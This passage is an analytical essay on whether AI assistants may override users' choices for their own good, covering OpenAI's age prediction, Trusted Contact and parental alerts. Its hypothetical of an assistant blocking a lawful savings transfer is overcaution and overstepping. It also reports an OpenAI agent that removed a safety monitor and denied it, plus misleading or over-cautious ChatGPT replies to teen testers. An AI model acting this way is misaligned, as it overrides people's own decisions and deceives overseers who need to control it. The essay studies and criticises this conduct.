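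*SIGMA (2026)*, a paper on training AI models to follow a written specification, combines this objection with Mill's in a principle about being helpful without being paternalistic. The principle describes withholding help because a person supposedly can't handle it as "both disrespectful and usually mistaken". Better prediction could make "usually mistaken" false. But the principle also says that a model usurps a user's choice when it substitutes its judgment for hers on matters that are hers to decide, and a model would still be doing this even if its predictions were always right.

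Conly replies that this kind of respect is inhumane because it leaves people to suffer for mistakes that almost everyone makes. Her anti-freeze example is less of a problem for Kantians than it seems, because the man has decided to have a sports drink, and stopping him from drinking anti-freeze helps him carry out that decision. Blocking the user's transfer, however, defeats her decision to risk her savings on a business.

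People already accept that someone can have expertise about a decision without having the authority to make it. A lawyer may be nearly certain that her client should settle a case, but the client decides. *Who Does Your AI Work For? (2026)* argues that AI assistants should have duties like those of a lawyer or trustee, who must put the client's interests first. Under its proposal, an assistant may sometimes depart from what the user asks, depending on how severe, likely and immediate the harm is and whether it falls on other people. But the paper concludes that the assistant should be an adviser that preserves the user's agency, not a moral authority.

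The Kantian view is hardest to accept when the harm is enormous and the interference trivial. Few people would refuse to hold a stranger back for ten seconds to save his life, even if he objected. Anyone who allows this exception must say how much harm outweighs how much disrespect, which makes forecasts of harm relevant again. But she can still give respect enough weight that blocking a person's main project in life is much harder to justify than a ten-second delay.

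### A perfect predictor

If a predictor could predict with certainty what would happen to each user, and how satisfied she would be, both if the assistant blocked her and if it didn't, some of the objections to overriding her would disappear.

| Objection to the override | With a perfect predictor |
|---|---|
| A general presumption may not fit her | Disappears |
| A good average result may hide users whom the block harms | Disappears, because the assistant can leave those users alone |
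| Outsiders don't know her circumstances or biases | Disappears |
| Overruling her is unpleasant and gives her less practice at deciding | Becomes part of the forecast, as far as it affects her welfare |
| The measure of welfare isn't hers | Remains, unless she chose it |
| The company has interests of its own | Remains |
| The decision was hers to make | Remains |

Better prediction could make the company's interests a bigger problem, because a company that knew exactly what each user would regret would also know how far it could push her before she left. Rizzo and Whitman treat planners' incentives as separate from their knowledge, and Sunstein warns that self-interested companies could use AI to exploit people's biases.

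A perfect predictor would also make most overrides unnecessary. If the assistant had never been wrong and told the user that she would regret the transfer, she would usually decide against it. Some people would persist because of a craving or a swindler's lies, and soft paternalists would allow the assistant to stop them. Others who persisted would accept the forecast and still want to go ahead, perhaps because they would rather fail than never try. A welfarist could argue that blocking them would make their lives go better, but not that it would correct a factual mistake.

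### General rules and personal overrides

Many people who dislike paternalism accept laws that make them wear seat belts. Supporters of these laws claim that belts save many lives with little burden on each driver, and this claim doesn't depend on predicting that any particular driver will crash. Someone who drives for fifty years without an accident therefore can't complain that the law was wrong about her. Everyone can read the law and campaign against it, and the legislators who pass it usually have to wear belts too.

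When an assistant blocks a user's transfer, the block implies that she in particular would be better off without it. If that is false, the company can only reply that its policy works well on average, which amounts to admitting that it applied a general rule. The rule blocks everyone with a score of 80% or more, but each user sees only her own score and blocked transfer, so users can't easily compare cases or object together.

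Conly's argument supports general rules much better than personal overrides. She wants an elected government to pass paternalistic laws, but she doesn't want individuals interfering in each other's lives, which she calls chaotic and inefficient. She says that shared weaknesses in reasoning give no group a reason to rule over others. A private company that blocks its customers' transfers lacks the democratic mandate of an elected government.

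One can test an override by asking whether the public would accept the same restriction as a law. A law against putting one's life savings into a new business would probably fail, because too many voters would want to keep that option. An assistant could impose the same restriction on a few thousand users scattered across the country without a vote.

Public rules can be oppressive as well. Mill's strongest argument against interference in private life, by his own account, is that when the majority interferes, it probably does so wrongly and "in the wrong place", because it mistakes its own tastes for moral truths. He was thinking of laws such as the bans on alcohol in nearly half of the United States at the time. People who wanted to drink could contest those laws openly but had no guarantee of winning.

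### Is personalizing kinder?

The best argument for personalizing general rules is that they also burden people who don't need them. Sunstein gives several examples. Calorie labels seem to have more effect on people who already control their eating than on people who struggle to. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks have the same flaw, and the average person in a large sample would have paid about $1 to avoid seeing them. Some people value reports on their home energy use, while others would pay not to get them. He concludes that targeted measures would do more good than treating everyone alike. Rizzo and Whitman agree that the ideal junk food tax would differ for each person, though in 2009 they considered individual taxes impractical.

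Judging policies by individual prospects can also favour targeting the people most at risk. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, discusses the conflict between helping them and saving the greatest number of people. Halving a risk of 1 in 10,000 for a million people saves about 50 lives, whereas halving a risk of 1 in 100 for a thousand people saves about five. But each of the thousand gains a hundred times as much as each of the million, so each has a stronger individual claim to help. John finds that judging by individual prospects fits our intuitions in many such cases, though perhaps not all.

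These are convincing reasons to personalize advice and warnings. If the assistant warns only the users likely to benefit, the others don't have to read a useless warning, and those who get one can still ignore it. A personalized override also affects fewer people than a general ban, but it restricts those people just as much, and the assistant has to examine everyone to decide whom to leave alone.

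The Cosmos Institute essay describes an AI system that detects that someone eats sensibly all day but loses control at 10pm, and leaves her alone when she doesn't need help. That system only rearranges her options. If it could also remove options, she would depend on its approval even on days when it didn't intervene, because each choice would go through only if the system had checked it and not blocked it. A seat belt law, by contrast, doesn't require a driver who has buckled up to get approval for each journey.

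A user can avoid this dependence by choosing the restriction herself. Rizzo and Whitman describe a worker who tends to drink away his cash wages on the way home. He can take a route that avoids the bar, or ask his employer to pay the money into his bank account. An assistant could similarly offer its user a two-day hold on any transfer above an amount she picks. Rizzo and Whitman think an outsider can find out whether a better method of self-control is worth the burden to someone only by offering it and seeing whether that person accepts.

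## What AI assistants do when they predict harm or vulnerability

AI companies have already released systems that act on predictions about users, and they ask the user's permission first for only some of them. OpenAI runs three in ChatGPT. One estimates whether a user is a child, one can alert a friend when an adult seems likely to harm herself, and one can alert a teenager's parents.

### Guessing a user's age

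According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), ChatGPT's age predictor uses behaviour and account details, including how long an account has existed, when its owner is usually active, how she uses it over time and the age she gave. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics she talks about. If the predictor estimates that she may be under 18, her account can move into ChatGPT for Teens, a restricted version for users aged 13 to 17. This can happen even if she gave an adult date of birth at sign-up and has used the adult version before.

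*ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) describes the restricted version of the chatbot launched in August 2026. This version should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings, and it should remind users to take breaks more often. It also limits graphic violence and sexual, romantic or violent role play. An adult who ends up in this version by mistake can still ask about most things but loses access to some lawful material available to other adults.

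When OpenAI restricts an account, the owner gets an email and a prompt to verify her age. She does this through an outside company, Persona, with a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimate of her age. Once she has verified that she is an adult, OpenAI lifts the restrictions and stops running age prediction on her account. The selfie check is presumably also a prediction, so an adult who looks 16 may need the ID.

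The predictor makes errors in both directions. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the system at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. With about 100 million under-age users a week, that would put about 12 million minors in the adult version. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults, some of them paying subscribers, who were stuck in the teen version. OpenAI concedes on its help page that age prediction is "not perfect" but gives no error rate for adults there. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so each percentage point of error among adults would affect roughly 9 million people.

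OpenAI says it defaults to the safer experience when it isn't confident about someone's age, which amounts to setting a low threshold for restricting users. If treating a child as an adult is nine times as bad as treating an adult as a child, then under the threshold formula, the company should restrict anyone with more than a 10% chance of being under 18. Among users just above that threshold, it would restrict about nine adults for every child it protected.

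Few people object to restricting what a 13-year-old sees for her own good, and Mill exempted children from his argument. The dispute is over adults whom OpenAI's system mistakes for children. OpenAI doesn't claim to know better than such an adult what she should read, and it wouldn't restrict her if it knew her age. She objects to having to hand over a picture of her face or her passport to get what other adults already have. One Reddit user in TechRadar's article called the system a "great way to force people to upload selfies", and another threatened to cancel their subscription if OpenAI asked for a selfie.

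A user who disputes a prediction about her age has a better appeal than the user in the savings case, because age is a present fact that she can prove with a passport. No document can show that the user in the savings case won't regret a transfer in five years.

In *ChatGPT for Teens*, Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested whether ChatGPT's age predictor would identify children. Testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and then behaved like young teenagers for seven days. They sent about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as locker combinations, middle-school homework and needing their parents' permission. They also told ChatGPT that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version. Seven days may be too short for a predictor that relies on patterns over time, but the predictor apparently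 gave little weight to users' own statements of their age, the most direct evidence it could have had. This may be because adults also write "I'm 13" in stories and jokes.

### A contact chosen in advance

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a system that adults must turn on themselves. The user names one other adult, such as a friend or relative, who has a week to accept. Once that person accepts, the system works in four steps.

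1. Automated monitoring detects that she may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests a serious safety concern.
2. ChatGPT tells her that it may notify her contact. It encourages her to get in touch with that person herself and suggests ways to start the conversation.
3. A small team of trained people reviews the case, aiming to finish within an hour.
4. If they think the concern may be serious, the contact gets a short message that self-harm came up, with encouragement to check in. The message contains no transcript or details of the chat.

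She can remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw.

An alert she asked for in advance isn't paternalistic. She may have asked for it because she expects to hide her distress when it is worst. OpenAI therefore has to show that the system does what she signed up for, rather than that the company knows better than she does what is good for her.

Her consent covers only what she agreed to, so a company that began alerting contacts about drinking or debt would need to ask her again. She can also remove the contact, even during a crisis. This makes the arrangement less protective, but easier to justify because it doesn't permanently bind her to her earlier decision.

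Consent probably also makes the alerts more accurate, because people who name a contact are more likely than others to need one. If 1.5% of the people who sign up were in danger, compared with 0.15% of all users, about 58% of the hypothetical detector's flags would be correct instead of about 12%. A false alarm also does less harm when it leads to a call from a friend who agreed to help than when it brings the police, as Facebook's suicide prediction can.

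Human review removes false alarms, but it can also remove correct alerts. Suppose reviewers dismiss nine in ten of the mistaken flags and one in ten of the correct ones. At the lower rate of danger, the share of alerts that are correct rises from 12% to about 55%, while the share of people in danger whose contact receives an alert falls from 90% to 81%. Review also lets OpenAI's staff read private conversations, including those of people who were never in danger. OpenAI accepts that an alert may not reflect exactly what someone is going through, but its announcement gives no figures for false alarms or missed cases.

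### Alerts that did not come

Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive alerts about suicide, self-harm and violence. OpenAI added alerts about eating disorders when it launched the teen version. Common Sense Media tested what triggers the alerts by setting up more than a dozen new accounts for four invented teenagers and linking each account to a parent's. The testers described a crisis explicitly from the first few messages, in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour, but no alerts arrived.

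Four alerts did arrive on accounts with longer histories. Before the launch, testers sent 990 prompts from one account over several weeks. Child psychiatrists had judged that 541 of these called for crisis resources. The parent received two alerts, three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message. After the launch, another account with 450 prompts also produced two alerts, each within an hour of testing on the subject. These counts don't give a rate of missed cases, because one alert can cover many messages from the same child.

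Common Sense Media infers that alerts depend on an account's history and not on how serious a message is. OpenAI responded that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. Some of the new accounts had been linked for less time than that, but others for longer. Fowler (2026), a member of the testing organization, reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that alerts failed well beyond three hours, so the delay doesn't explain every missed alert. But account history may not be the cause either, because the new accounts were free and the ones that produced alerts were paid.

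An unreliable alert can be worse than none if parents depend on it. In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media says that parents who believe OpenAI's announcements will expect the chatbot to tell them if their child is in trouble. These parents may then assume that their child is fine if they don't receive an alert.

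A correct alert could also make a crisis worse if the linked parent is the danger. One of the invented teenagers, 14-year-old Amara, lives with an abusive father, and one of the test messages warned that the user's father would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. Trusted Contact reduces this risk by letting adult users choose who receives the alert.

ChatGPT's replies to the teenagers also included both missed and unnecessary referrals. After the launch, 74% of replies to the 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource referred the user to a hotline, a professional or another medical resource, down from 77%. The share naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, but the share encouraging the user to tell a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. ChatGPT also offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which needed one. A teenager who sees referrals that often may stop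 reading them.

ChatGPT also asked fewer questions after the launch. Before it, nearly every reply to a prompt that called for a crisis resource included a question, such as whether the user felt faint right now. Afterwards, only 13% did. Asking is often the easiest way to find out whether a worrying pattern applies to a particular person. The tests can't show that the teen version caused the change, because OpenAI may have altered the underlying model during the same weeks.

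In one conversation, a tester posing as a 13-year-old girl described hearing voices and not sleeping for three days, then wrote that it was a joke and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT said it had removed the disclosures from its memory but still recommended talking to an adult. A child's wishes are a poor reason to drop the subject when she may be psychotic.

### What companies tell their models about users' choices

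OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the October 2026 version, which is organized around five values, including human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI takes human agency to mean strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

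Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage from the Spec that closely resembles the savings case. According to the passage, a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". The Spec's example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out and help her reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what she might eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made".

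An assistant following this rule could show the user the 80% score and ask whether she had considered keeping some of the money back. If she still wanted to make the transfer, it couldn't use the score as a reason to block her. The rule also provides a reply to the common defence that overrides only carry out what the person would want if she thought about it properly. Like the objection from respect, this reply holds even if the forecast is right, because she hasn't yet done that thinking or changed her mind.

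In an earlier explanation of the Spec, OpenAI said it wants models to follow a chain of instructions from the company, developers and users, even when some people might disagree with the result. It gave human autonomy and intellectual freedom as its reasons.

But the rule covers only what GPT decides. The age predictor is a separate system, and it can act against what a user has said about herself. A bank could also build a hold on large transfers into its own software, so GPT would not decide when to apply it.

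Models also don't always follow the rules. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Common Sense Media found an example involving the rules for users under 18, which are meant to discourage emotional dependence. When a tester wrote that friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it answered "You don't have to stop talking to me", before and after the launch.

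Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and also warns that Claude may not always live up to them. Anthropic prefers broad principles because specific rules can work badly in situations nobody foresaw, but it absolutely prohibits a few especially high-stakes kinds of behaviour. Relying on broad principles makes it harder for users to predict when Claude will refuse.

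A user should at least know when an AI assistant has refused her request. Under a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Claude may decline all or part of a task without giving its reasons, but it should be open about not helping. The passage compares this to a "transparent conscientious objector", someone who refuses to take part but doesn't stop others from going ahead. By that standard, Claude could decline to send a user's savings, and she could still send them through her bank's website. It couldn't send half the money and imply that it had sent everything. But if Claude didn't give its reasons, she might not know what information would change its answer.

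### Refusals and overrides

Some refusals protect users from themselves. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse to give adults or children instructions for suicide or self-harm, and to direct them to crisis services instead. But ChatGPT is responding to the user's own request, whereas the assistant in the savings case acts on a score built from other people's records. ChatGPT also only withholds its help, which is a restriction rather than an override.

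Other limits protect people besides the user, such as parental alerts about violence and the Model Spec's restrictions on exposing private information. An agent can also disobey without protecting anyone. Constantin reports that one of OpenAI's agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Cases like that are a reason to worry about whether people can control agents, but they aren't paternalism.

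None of the three ChatGPT systems cancels a payment or reverses anything else an adult does outside the chat. OpenAI's published rules for its models also weigh against the override in the savings case. Neither fact shows how often personal agents refuse, delay or reverse lawful choices in practice. To show that, companies would have to publish counts of these interventions, separating those meant to protect the user from those meant to protect others.

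Blocks can also be easy to evade. Parents can set Quiet Hours, when ChatGPT shuts down for their child, but Common Sense Media found that a teenager can get around them by changing the time zone on her device. Parents can also set Study Hours, when new chats start in a tutoring mode, but the teenager can leave that mode by deleting a short prefix from her message. An adult whose assistant blocks a transfer has more ways around the block than a teenager does, unless the assistant controls all her access to her money.

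### How the designs compare

| | Age prediction | Trusted Contact | Parental alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to the user | Email and prompt after the account moves | Warning before any alert | Misleading in one test |
| Reversibility | Restrictions come off after verification | Nobody can unsend an alert | Nobody can unsend an alert |
| Appeal | Selfie or identity document | No formal appeal, but people review each case before an alert goes out | No described route |
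| Consent | OpenAI doesn't ask for it | The user gives it in advance and can withdraw it | The teenager chooses to link accounts and can unlink them |
| Error rates from OpenAI | None on its help page | None in its announcement | None in its replies to the tests |

Trusted Contact is the easiest of the three to justify, because the user agrees to it and gets a warning before anyone else is alerted. The warning matters more here than in age prediction, because an alert can't be undone once a friend has read it. A parental alert can't be undone either, but in one test using a 16-year-old's account, ChatGPT said it wouldn't contact her parents, although alerts were switched on. That may have been true of the chatbot itself if a separate system sends the alerts, but a teenager could hardly be expected to know the difference.

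Age prediction has the best appeal process, but a company can't work out its error rate from appeals. Suppose the predictor wrongly restricts 100,000 adults and 30,000 of them verify their age. OpenAI would learn of 30,000 mistakes, while the other 70,000 adults would still look like teenagers in its records. It could get a better estimate by paying a random sample of restricted and unrestricted users to verify their ages. After a Trusted Contact alert, it could ask the user and the contact whether the alert was justified. That would reveal false alarms but not missed cases. To find those, OpenAI would need test accounts or follow-up interviews with users who had agreed to them.

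An assistant that held large transfers at the user's request could borrow from these designs. It would tell the user as soon as a hold began and explain why. The company would publish how many people went ahead after a hold and how many of them later regretted it. A passport or selfie could not show how the user will feel in five years, so her confirmation at the end of the hold would have to be enough to release the money.
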